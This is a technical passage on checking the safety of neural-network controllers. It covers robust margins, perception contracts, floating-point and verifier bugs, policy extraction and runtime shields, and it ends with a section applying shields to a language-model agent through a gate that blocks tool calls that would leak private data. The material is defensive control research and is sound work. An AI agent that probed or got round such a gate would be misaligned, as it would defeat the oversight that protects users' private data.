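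| Search for the worst violation | Termination for linear models and single neurons | Speed in each round |
| Use a gradient attack before the verifier | Faster rounds | No part of the final proof, but it doesn't guarantee termination |

Most neural methods instead try to make the loop more likely to succeed. Chang and colleagues started training from a standard controller design, and Li and colleagues note that counterexample-guided training often needs such carefully chosen initial weights. It can also produce networks that are hard to verify. Training on the verifier's bounds helps with this, and for a drone model it produced a network that took a fifth of the time to verify. Li and colleagues still add counterexamples to the training, and split any region where the bound remains too loose.

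It also makes sense to search for real violations during the certificate search, since a designer who finds a crash can stop looking for a certificate. If the policy is safe but the learner keeps failing, both searches may continue indefinitely.

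## What can still go wrong after the check has passed?

When a verifier accepts a certificate, it has proved a statement about three formulas, which describe the policy, the system's motion and the unsafe states. The physical system can still crash if any of these formulas is wrong or if the verifier has a bug. A wrong model or an incomplete specification can cause any controller to fail, including a finite-state machine built with SafeWin. The other problems arise from the neural network or are made worse by it.

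### Brakes that are weaker than the model

Policy 3 brakes by min(2, max(0, 3v − d + 1)), and the earlier proof covers every state with B ≥ 0. Suppose the real brakes deliver only 75% of the commanded force. The vehicle starts at (3, 3), where B = 0, and the push is 1 in every step:

| Step | d | v | Braking commanded | Braking delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
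| 2 | −1.5 | 2 | | |

The vehicle crashes in two steps from a state that the certificate marks as safe. It also crashes from its usual start at (7, 0). Under a constant push of 1, it slowly approaches the wall and passes it on the tenth step.

Even a tiny loss of braking force would break the guarantee. When the vehicle is at the wall, policy 3 brakes by exactly 1, which is just enough to cancel the largest push. With brakes at 99%, that push would move the vehicle 0.01 past the wall.

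The usual remedy is a robust margin. The designer gives the opponent control of the brake strength, say anywhere from 75% to 100%, and the verifier checks the policy against every combination of strength and push. A wider range requires longer stopping distances:

| Weakest brakes allowed | Distance needed at speed 1 | At speed 2 | At speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
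| 60% | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| 50% | No distance is enough | No distance is enough | No distance is enough |

With a 75% limit, 20 of the 28 winning grid states remain, and none of them has speed 3. A policy that always applies full braking passes the new check. Policy 3 has to change, because no certificate can cover a starting state from which the policy crashes.

The margin protects only against the errors the designer included. At (3, 2), on the edge of the new safe set, braking at 70% strength leads to a crash on the third step. The model doesn't include a delay between the command and the braking, so no range of brake strengths covers it.

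Another remedy is to learn the model from measurements. Wooding and colleagues did this with a noise-free run and a complete list of the terms the model could contain. The run must also be varied enough to tell the terms apart. If the vehicle never brakes during the recording, every brake strength fits the data equally well. They also describe the scenario approach, which gives a probabilistic guarantee that strengthens with more data, and methods that assume a known limit on how sharply the system can vary. Each of these methods replaces the assumption that the equations are right with a different one, and none helps if the brakes wear out after the recording.

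*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) describes the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator's behaviour and reality that can make a trained policy fail on a real robot. If the designer trains and verifies the policy in the same simulator, an error in that simulator affects both steps, and further tests there won't reveal it.

### Dangers that the specification leaves out

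The braking specification covers only the wall. Suppose another vehicle follows one unit behind, also at speed 3, and reacts one step late. At (3, 3), policy 3 brakes fully. Without a push, the braking vehicle's speed drops to 1 while the follower still travels at 3, so the follower hits it even though the policy has met its specification.

Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, dealt with this danger in a simulated car that has to stop before a row of traffic cones. Braking as early as possible always protects the cones, but a car behind may then hit the braking car, so they added a following car to the specification. The first controller their method produced was safe on a simplified model that contained only the cones, but in the full simulator it sometimes braked too early, and the following car hit the controlled car.

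Adding the missing danger to the braking example would double the number of state variables from two to four, because the model would also have to include the follower's speed and distance. If a verifier splits each variable's range into 100 parts, the number of boxes grows from 10,000 to 100 million. The designer must also model how the follower behaves. Ghosh and colleagues assumed that it knows about the cones and will brake optimally, which leaves out a distracted driver. Dangers that nobody has thought of would still be missing from the model.

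### A network can pass while the closed loop fails

Many network verifiers check *open-loop* properties, which relate one input of the network to one output, such as "at speed 3 and within distance 3 of the wall, brake fully". Policy 2, which weights speed by 2 instead of 3, satisfies this property. It still crashes from (7, 0) when the pushes are real numbers, because it brakes too late in other states. A policy's safety depends on the sequence of its actions and on how the vehicle responds.

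The ACAS Xu networks show the same gap on a larger scale. They come from an early prototype of a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. One well-known property requires the network to command a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This property is open-loop, as are the 186 competition problems that three tools solved in 2026.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked instead whether the aircraft ever come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This leaves finitely many inputs, so a program can run the networks on each one. The method then works backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time. If it reaches a valid starting state, Bak and Tran replay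 the encounter with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If the replay is safe, they make the grid finer and repeat.

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Full range of speeds | Near-collisions in the original system, usually found in under a minute |
| Drone flies at 1,000–1,200 ft/s | Proof that the rounded system is safe (3.7 million cases, 32 minutes) |
| Drone flies at 950–1,000 ft/s | Near-collision in the original system at 964.1 ft/s |
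| Slower intruder, any drone speed | Near-collision in the original system with the intruder at 390.1 ft/s |

In one case, the drone was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. When the advice switched, the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −π to π, which represent the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

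Random testing would have found some failures, but few of the surprising ones. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or one in about 21 million encounters. The fastest drone in any simulated same-altitude failure flew at 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a failure with a drone flying at 882 ft/s.

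Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. The failures are more convincing because they occur even under these ideal conditions. But the safety proof is weaker, because it doesn't cover an intruder that turns. The proof also applies only to the rounded system, so the drone would need to use the same rounding in flight, which usually reduces performance slightly.

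Even after the check has passed, a proof about the network alone can be mistaken for a proof about the closed loop, which is the network together with the system it controls. Reactive synthesis mostly avoids this mistake because a winning region already describes the closed loop, as does a barrier certificate.

### Camera images

The checks so far give the policy the true distance and speed. A camera-based policy receives an image instead, and no formula specifies which images a given state can produce. The same distance looks different at night, in rain or next to a brightly coloured car. Finite-state controllers also depend on sensors, but a sensor that outputs a few bits is much easier to model than a camera whose images pass through a neural network.

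Ghosh and colleagues replaced the camera and its network with a simple surrogate, which gives a range of possible distance estimates for each true distance. Their loop works as follows:

1. Start with a surrogate that has no errors.
2. Use CEGIS to find controller settings that are safe with the surrogate.
3. Run the full simulator, including the images, and search for a violation. If a fixed number of attempts finds none, stop.
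4. Group the estimation errors from the failed runs into clusters, widen the surrogate's ranges to include them, and go back to step 2.

The controller has two settings, a distance threshold and a speed. When the estimated distance is below the threshold, the controller uses the estimate to brake just hard enough to stop. Above the threshold, it slows to the set speed regardless of the exact estimate. The first round chose 25 metres and 7.02 m/s. Simulation then produced runs in which the network placed the cones within 25 metres although they were much farther away. After an update, the few remaining failures all involved a broken-down car similar in colour to the cones. The final settings were 16.5 metres and 7.6 m/s, and the surrogate had used 40 counterexamples.

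In a second test, a car had to stay in its lane using a camera and a compass. After only 11 failed runs, the loop found settings that relied far more on the compass, because the camera's errors were larger.

Neither result is a proof. Step 3 only samples runs, so it can miss a violation, and the surrogate assumes zero error wherever the failed runs provided no data. An expert also has to choose the surrogate's state variables and supply its equations of motion.

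*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a *perception contract* with two requirements. The contract must include every estimate the real perception system can produce, at least under the conditions the contract covers, and the closed loop must stay safe for every estimate the contract allows. A verifier can prove the second requirement, but only data can support the first.

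In the braking example, the contract could say that the estimated distance D is never off by more than 0.5. Policy 3 is unsafe under this contract, since an estimate that is slightly too large makes it brake too little at the wall. But consider

u = −min(2, max(0, 3v − D + 1.5)).

For every estimate within the contract, this policy brakes at least as hard as policy 3 does with the true distance. The earlier proof still holds with stronger braking, so the new policy is safe. But if the error can reach 0.6, the vehicle may brake by only 0.9 at the wall, and a push of 1 causes a crash.

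The verifier can prove properties of the closed loop, but it is harder to show that the camera-based perception system behaves as the proof requires. Researchers have used data to build these requirements, called contracts, for lane keeping and automated landing, but they tested whether the real perception system met them only on recorded inputs and outputs. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee that covers both the safety analysis and the check of perception in the place where the system will operate. This guarantee is more realistic than assuming a fixed error limit, but it no longer rules out every crash.

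Other researchers try to model the images themselves. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses geometric transformations to map each state to a set of images that a verifier can bound. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a perception surrogate with extra inputs for the variation between images of the same state, and bounds everything the surrogate can produce. Both approaches let the verifier follow the closed loop from state to image to action, but their proofs don't cover real images that the mapping or surrogate can't produce.

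### Rounding

Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add terms in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs. A finite-state controller that works only with bits doesn't have this problem.

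Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a proof. Using MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier, they looked for images where it only just verified that no small change could alter an image classifier's output. They then searched for a small change that did. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five ways of running the network, and the search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The worst result was 25 out of 32, for a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors.

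Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of verified claims are wrong. For an ordinary braking controller, a one-millimetre margin would probably be far larger than any rounding error. But Jia and Rinard warn that a margin guarantees nothing if the verifier's arithmetic is unsound, since some networks can make the error much larger.

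The risk is greater when the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that correct bounds on the exact network needn't hold for the network as it runs on a real computer. None of the ten verifier setups they tested reliably detected behaviour that appears only on particular hardware or software. More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't solve this, because the verifier would still be checking the exact network.

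A verifier can instead follow the deployed system's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. Its guarantee then applies only to that setup, which must perform the operations in the same order every time. Another option is to restrict the network to a coarse set of numbers, so that rounding errors disappear. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have done much less work on training and verifying such networks.

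Software verifiers can also check the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general software verifiers on 912 problems. In the basic setup, ESBMC settled 162 problems with no wrong answers, while CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

The tolerance δ in solvers such as dReal is a smaller concern, since it can cause false alarms but not false proofs.

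### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming mistake. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples that standard attacks couldn't find. Any verifier that certifies one of these cases as safe must have a bug.

The test exposed errors in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, one of α,β-CROWN's two search modes reported all nine properties as proved. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used the same code library, which treated every pooling layer (a layer that averages small patches of an image) as moving by exactly one patch width at a time. On networks where this was false, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. The developers have fixed this bug, but the cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

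Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools at VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such case, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. These numbers don't show how many proofs were false. On most problems, the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

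Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the limits exactly to count against another tool's proof.

A verifier can also produce a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. Verifying a mature network verifier directly would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). A reported violation is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample. To prove that no violation exists, the verifier records how it split the problem into cases and why a violation is impossible in each, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes.

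The proof for policy 3 contains such a case. It rules out 3v' > d + 3 by adding the bound v' ≤ v + 1 twice and the bound v' ≤ d − 2v once. A verifier only has to record the multipliers 2 and 1. The checker can then repeat the addition, however the verifier found them.

According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of cases in a verification proof, and so the proof's size, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The proof checker may also make rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, and describes an external checker written in Imandra as more reliable.

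Only a handful of tools offer such proofs, according to *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), which adds one whose proofs an independent checker can read. That tool produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests. *TorchLean* (2026) instead proves some bounding methods correct in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but it doesn't yet include the full search method of α,β-CROWN. The VNN-COMP organisers want to require proofs eventually, but a tool can currently win the competition without them.

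### A network that changes after the check

Developers often retrain a network on new data or compress it to run on a smaller computer. If a compression program stores each weight as a power of two, it could change policy 3's speed weight from 3 to 2. That would turn policy 3 into policy 2, and whole-number tests from (7, 0) wouldn't reveal the fault.

The developers of the ACAS Xu networks trained them to imitate a large table of turn commands, reducing its size by a factor of 1,000. A safety proof for the table wouldn't have applied to the networks. Jia and Rinard point out that smaller changes, such as a less precise number format or a faster way of computing the same layer, can also invalidate a proof that accounts for rounding.

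A learned policy must be verified again after retraining, just as a finite-state controller must be checked again after an edit. But retraining can change every weight at once, which makes it harder to tell which parts of the old proof still apply. The safest remedy is to verify the exact version that will run. Testing the old certificate on the new policy can save time, because the verifier can do this without a new search. If the certificate fails, the learner has to look for another, and repeating that search after frequent updates can take a lot of computation.

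A margin can cover small changes without a full new proof. The camera-based policy adds 1.5 where policy 3 adds 1. If its distance estimate were exact, compression could reduce the sum 3v − D + 1.5 by up to 0.5, and the policy would still brake as hard as policy 3. But camera error may already use up the whole margin. With a camera error of 0.5 and a compression error of 0.1, the vehicle brakes by only 0.9 at the wall, so a push of 1 moves it past the wall.

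## Can the network be replaced or overruled by something easier to verify?

Some networks are too hard to verify, and others change so often that each proof soon stops applying. In both cases, a designer can use a component that the original loop handles well. They can replace the network with something simpler that behaves much like it, such as a decision tree or a short program. Or they can leave the network in charge and add a *shield*, a runtime component that replaces any action that would take the system out of a winning region.

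### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe an algorithm called VIPER that trains a decision tree to imitate a network. Copying the network's actions along its own runs isn't enough, because the tree makes mistakes and ends up in states the network never visited. VIPER therefore works as follows:

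1. Run the network and record each state with the network's action.
2. Train a tree on these examples, and give more weight to states where a wrong action is costly.
3. Run the tree, and compute what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the list and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 2 is the network's expected future reward minus the expected future reward after the worst possible action. On the braking grid, (3, 3) would get a large weight because anything less than full braking can lead to a crash.

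A tree for the braking example could have two tests. It brakes fully if v > 1. Otherwise, it brakes fully if d < 3 and coasts if not. This tree chooses the same action as policy 3 in 22 of the 28 winning grid states, and it is easier to verify. Full braking never takes the vehicle out of the winning region, so only the coasting case needs checking. In that case, v is at most 1 and d is at least 3, so v' is at most 2. The next value of B is the minimum of d − v', d − 2v' + 1 and d − 3v' + 3. These are at least 1, 0 and 0, so B stays at least 0.

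The proof covers the tree, not the network. The policy with a bump at d = 3.5 agrees with policy 3 at every whole-number distance, so it matches the tree in the same 22 states, but it crashes.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What the check proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for 10 steps of a linearised model |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The repaired tree never loses |
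| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five states can change before the action does |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

A decision tree trained to imitate a toy Pong network played perfectly in tests, but an SMT solver found a failure. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Adding one node to the tree fixed this, and so did a slightly longer paddle. The solver then proved in under five seconds that no failures remained. The original network didn't fail on this counterexample, so the imitation had probably introduced the fault. The network may have other faults that nobody has found.

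On Atari Pong, each check of the tree took under 2.9 seconds. For the same check on a network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the five states and timed out after an hour at the fifth. Network verifiers have improved a lot since then, so the gap would be smaller today.

Decision trees can't represent every policy well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if a tree approximates the network badly, the extracted policy performs badly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

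### Synthesising a program together with its proof

VIPER checks a tree only after training it, and a failed check leaves the repair to the designer. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, put the extraction inside a CEGIS loop. The designer supplies a template for the program, usually a linear function of the state, and another for a polynomial barrier certificate. The loop then works as follows:

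1. Pick an initial state that no program covers yet. This is the counterexample.
2. Search for coefficients that make the program act like the network, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states.
3. Search for a certificate for this program. If there is none in the template, halve the region of initial states around the counterexample and go back to step 2.
4. Store the program with the set of states that its certificate marks as safe.
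5. If the stored sets cover every initial state, join the programs with "if" and "else". Otherwise go back to step 1.

For an oscillator with position x and velocity y, the first program was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its certificate did not cover the initial state (2.249, 2), so the loop produced a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y. The two certificates together cover all the initial states, although neither does alone.

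If the loop finishes, the program is safe in the model, but it may never finish, because step 3 can keep halving the region forever. The model is also an approximation, since the method advances time in small fixed steps and replaces functions such as sine with polynomials.

### Extracting a finite-state machine

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one input to the next, so its output can depend on everything it has read. A finite-state machine is a natural replacement because it has memory too. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract one with Angluin's query learning, the method that QbfWin adapts. The network takes the teacher's role:

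1. The learner runs the network on chosen sequences and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. The method builds a second automaton by dividing the network's internal states into a few regions.
3. If the two automata disagree on a sequence, the network's own answer shows which is wrong.
4. If the learner's automaton is wrong, the sequence becomes a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its regions.
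5. The loop stops when the two automata agree.

Agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network, because both could be wrong in the same way. The counterexamples are more reliable, since the method runs the network on each one. One network classified 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples of simple email addresses perfectly, yet the method quickly found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method couldn't extract a usable automaton from that network within 400 seconds. On networks trained on small random languages, it recovered the exact language in 36 of 54 experiments. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the approach to transformers, where checking full equivalence is also generally intractable.

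Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extract finite-state controllers from recurrent neural networks for robots that can't observe their full state. They insert a small layer that rounds the network's memory to a few values, run the network, and record how the rounded memory changes. A model checker then computes the exact probability that the resulting controller meets its specification. If the probability is too low, the checker identifies the critical states. The method retrains the network on runs from those states if the controller's choices there are almost random, and allows more memory if the choices are definite but wrong.

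On a navigation problem with 160,000 states, the extracted controller needed nine memory states and reached its target without a collision with probability 0.98. The whole process took 8,173 seconds. A standard tool that works without a network ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. Carr and colleagues report results within 2% of the optimum, but on two smaller problems in their table, their results are 9–10% worse than the best known value. The guarantee is also weaker than in a safety game, because it assumes known probabilities instead of an opponent.

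### Overruling unsafe actions

A shield doesn't need to imitate the network. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one in four steps:

1. Write the safety specification as a finite automaton.
2. Write a second automaton that describes, perhaps coarsely, everything the environment can do.
3. Combine them into a safety game and compute its winning region.
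4. In each state, allow exactly those actions that stay in the winning region whatever the environment does next.

A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the policy choose first and replaces the action only if it isn't allowed, so it also works with an already trained network.

For example, a water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is up to 2 litres per second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since it could then overflow before the valve may close.

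For the vehicle, the shield can use the winning region d ≥ max(0, v − 1) + max(0, v − 2), the set where B ≥ 0. The shield computes where the proposed braking would lead under the worst-case push of 1 and accepts the action if B ≥ 0 there. At (3, 3), policy 1's braking of 1 fails this test, so the shield brakes by 2 instead. A shield that could sense the push would overrule policy 1 less often, because braking by 1 is enough at (3, 3) when there is no push.

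The shield changes the action in the eight winning grid states where policy 1 fails and accepts it in the other 20:

| State (d, v) | Policy 1's braking | Least braking the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 2), (4, 2), (5, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 3), (5, 3) | 0 | 2 |

Under a constant push of 1, policy 1 alone crashes on the fourth step. With the shield, the vehicle goes from (7, 0) through (6, 1), (4, 2), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and stops at the wall on the sixth step. The shield intervenes twice, at (4, 2) and (2, 2). Policy 3, which is safe without the shield, takes nine steps to reach the wall.

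### What still needs a proof

The safety argument for the shield does not depend on how the network chooses its actions. In every state of the winning area, either the proposed action keeps the vehicle inside or full braking does. The designer can therefore change the network's size or retrain it without a new proof. The shield also overrides the policy with the bump. At (3.5, 3) that policy coasts, but the shield predicts that coasting would give B = −2.5 and brakes fully instead.

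The shield's guarantee depends on the model being right. If the brakes deliver only 75% of their force, full braking from (3, 3) still ends in a crash, so a shield built for strong brakes can't prevent it. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the controller automatically wins any run in which the environment does something the model rules out, so the shield guarantees nothing for the rest of that run.

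The state estimate matters just as much. Suppose the vehicle is at (3, 3) but the shield receives a distance of 3.5. The shield would accept braking by 1.85 because it predicts B = 0.05. A push of 1 then takes the vehicle to (0.85, 2.15), and a second push of 1 takes it to (−0.3, 1.15) despite full braking. If the estimate is never off by more than 0.5, the shield can subtract 0.5 from the distance before its test. The tested distance then never exceeds the true distance, so every action the shield accepts is safe.

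The last part is the shield itself, which for the vehicle is a few lines of arithmetic and much easier to check than a network. In other systems the shield has to search for a safe action while the system runs. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a general solver can find such an action when one exists, but can't guarantee that one always does. A shield computed from a winning area has that guarantee. The paper lists the time needed to compute the replacement action as an open problem.

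### Comparing the routes

Zhu and colleagues used each extracted program in two ways, as a replacement for the network and as a shield around it. They tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables, in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In eight of the systems the network alone reached unsafe states, and the shield prevented all of these failures. Five of the eight are:

| System | State variables | Failures without a shield | Time to synthesise the program | Shield interventions | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
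|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 1,107 s | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 998 s | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 185 s | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,217 s | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 618 s | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The shielded network settled faster than the program on all 15 systems, so overruling the network reduced performance less than replacing it. Even on the oscillator, the shield intervened in under 2% of decisions (93,703 of five million), although about a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. Running the shield added 2% to 21% to the computing time. In the platoon, the network often produced another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield had to intervene many times to prevent each failure.

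*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield from the start performed better than agents that received one only after training, whose learned behavior could conflict with it. The shield usually has to stay on after training, because the network may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

| | Certify the network | Replace the network | Overrule the network |
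|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | This network in the model | The tree, program or machine in the model | Any network with this shield in the model |
| After retraining | Check again | Keep the old replacement, or extract and check a new one | No new check |
| Performance lost | None | Almost none for small trees, but some programs settled about 3 times more slowly | Depends on how often the shield intervenes |
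| Largest system | 9 state variables, or 13,659 if monotone | 18 state variables, or 160,000 discrete states | 18 state variables |

The last row is only a rough guide, because most of the large certified systems had no trained policy and 16 of the oscillator's 18 variables belong to a filter that smooths its signal.

A shield can also make retraining unnecessary. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole on the cart by 0.15 metres, the old network failed in three of 1,000 runs. They synthesised a new shield in 239 seconds, whereas training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds.

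### Shields for larger and continuous systems

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that extends shields to systems the original method couldn't handle: continuous systems with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball. The tool divides the state space into cells, simulates each action from several points in each cell, and solves a safety game on the cells. It then merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into a compact decision tree.

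The shield would be correct if the tool knew every cell that the system could reach from each cell. But simulation finds only some of these transitions, so the shield may allow an action that is unsafe in a rare case. More simulations reduce this risk without removing it. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The user can leave variables out, but leaving out the wrong one can make the shield unsafe. Abate describes the same difficulty for finite models of continuous systems in general, where algorithms produce either small models slowly or large ones quickly.

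*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) presents shields that also limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Such limits can make many more states unsafe. Suppose the vehicle's speed must never fall by more than 1 in a step. At speed 2 or 3, a controller that can't sense the push may brake by at most 1, and a constant push cancels that braking, so the winning region shrinks from 28 states to the 16 with speed 0 or 1.

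If the state records only position, the shield has to remember earlier positions to calculate these quantities. For a limit on acceleration, the obvious method stores the last three positions, but Cano and colleagues prove that two are enough and that one isn't. On a road with eight positions, this reduces the number of histories from 512 to 64. Their method can also handle the limits one at a time, discarding every history that is already losing because of speed before it considers acceleration. This reduces the computation needed for synthesis.

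Other work makes synthesis easier by splitting the problem or relaxing the guarantee. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the model into parts and computes their shields in parallel. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) learns a safe set from data. It uses some runs to enlarge the set and separate runs to certify it with a probabilistic guarantee. Few reinforcement learning projects use shields so far, which *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mainly to a lack of convenient software. The library it introduces still requires a model of the environment.

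### Do shields only move the problem?

A shield needs a winning region, which can be as hard to find as a certificate for the network when the system has many variables. The search is harder in one respect, because the controller's action is also unknown. A designer who couldn't certify the network may therefore be unable to build the shield either.

But the designer can choose a winning area that is much smaller and simpler than the full winning region. The rule "never faster than 1" can't certify policy 3, which breaks it, but the rule works as a shield around any policy because the shield keeps the vehicle within the limit. Under a constant push, this shield unnecessarily overrules policy 3 three times, and the vehicle stops at the wall after ten steps instead of nine.

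The shield can also ignore everything that doesn't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block without hitting a wall. The network received the car's position and heading, but the shield needed only information about which walls were within 60 pixels. Computing the shield took two seconds. Neider and Markgraf make a similar point about very large games, where a controller often has to account for only a small part of what the environment could do.

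This reply works only if a simple winning area exists and is large enough to be useful. A shield built from the single state (7, 0) would never let the vehicle move. Zhu and colleagues varied the degree of the polynomials that describe the area. For the pendulum, they found no area of degree 2 within two hours, but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. For the eight-car platoon, degree 2 took 173 seconds and degree 4 took 540, but the search at degree 8 timed out. Shields built from higher-degree areas generally intervened less often.

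The shield also has to observe the variables that matter for safety. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a network played a submarine game from screen images, while the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real submarine has gauges for both. But if a danger is visible only in a camera image, the shield needs a perception network of its own, and its guarantee depends on that network's accuracy.

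## Could the method check a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools. The model might read a file, run a command or send a message, and it sees each result before choosing the next call. The agent maps observations to actions, so it is a policy, and we can ask whether the loop that verified the braking policies could verify it too.

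| What the loop needs | Braking example | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| A state space | Distance and speed | The whole conversation, plus every file and outside system the agent can affect |
| A transition model | Two equations | No equations for what a web page contains or how a user replies |
| A formal unsafe set | d < 0 | Available for some rules only |
| A verifier that covers all inputs | A short case analysis | None for networks of this size |

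With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 pieces. Network verifiers still fail on many problems with small vision transformers, and large language models have billions of parameters.

Whether an unsafe set exists depends on the rule. "Never send a file marked private to an outside address" mentions only marks, addresses and calls, which software can record. "Do not mislead the user" depends on what is true and on what the user comes to believe. The same sentence can inform one reader and mislead another, so a record of tool calls can't show whether the agent broke this rule. A designer can sometimes write a narrower rule, such as requiring a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation. That stops the agent from refunding an invented amount, but the agent can still describe the refund misleadingly.

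### The file rule as a game

Nobody can verify the model, so we treat its output as the opponent's move. When the model proposes a tool call, a small program between the model and its tools, called the gate, acts as a shield by allowing or blocking the call.

Say the agent has access to one private file and one public report. Three bits describe the state, and all start at 0:

- c becomes 1 when the model reads private data.
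- r becomes 1 when private data enters the report. This happens if the agent copies the private file into it, or writes to it while c = 1, because the gate can't tell what the model's text contains.
- x becomes 1 when private data goes outside, and it stays 1.

The four states with x = 0 are safe. SafeWin keeps all four, because the gate can block any call and a blocked call changes nothing. The gate always refuses to send the private file itself to an outside address. Its other decisions depend on the state:

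| c | r | Send the report outside? | Send the model's own text outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | 0 | Allowed | Blocked |
| 0 | 1 | Blocked | Allowed |
| 1 | 1 | Blocked | Blocked |

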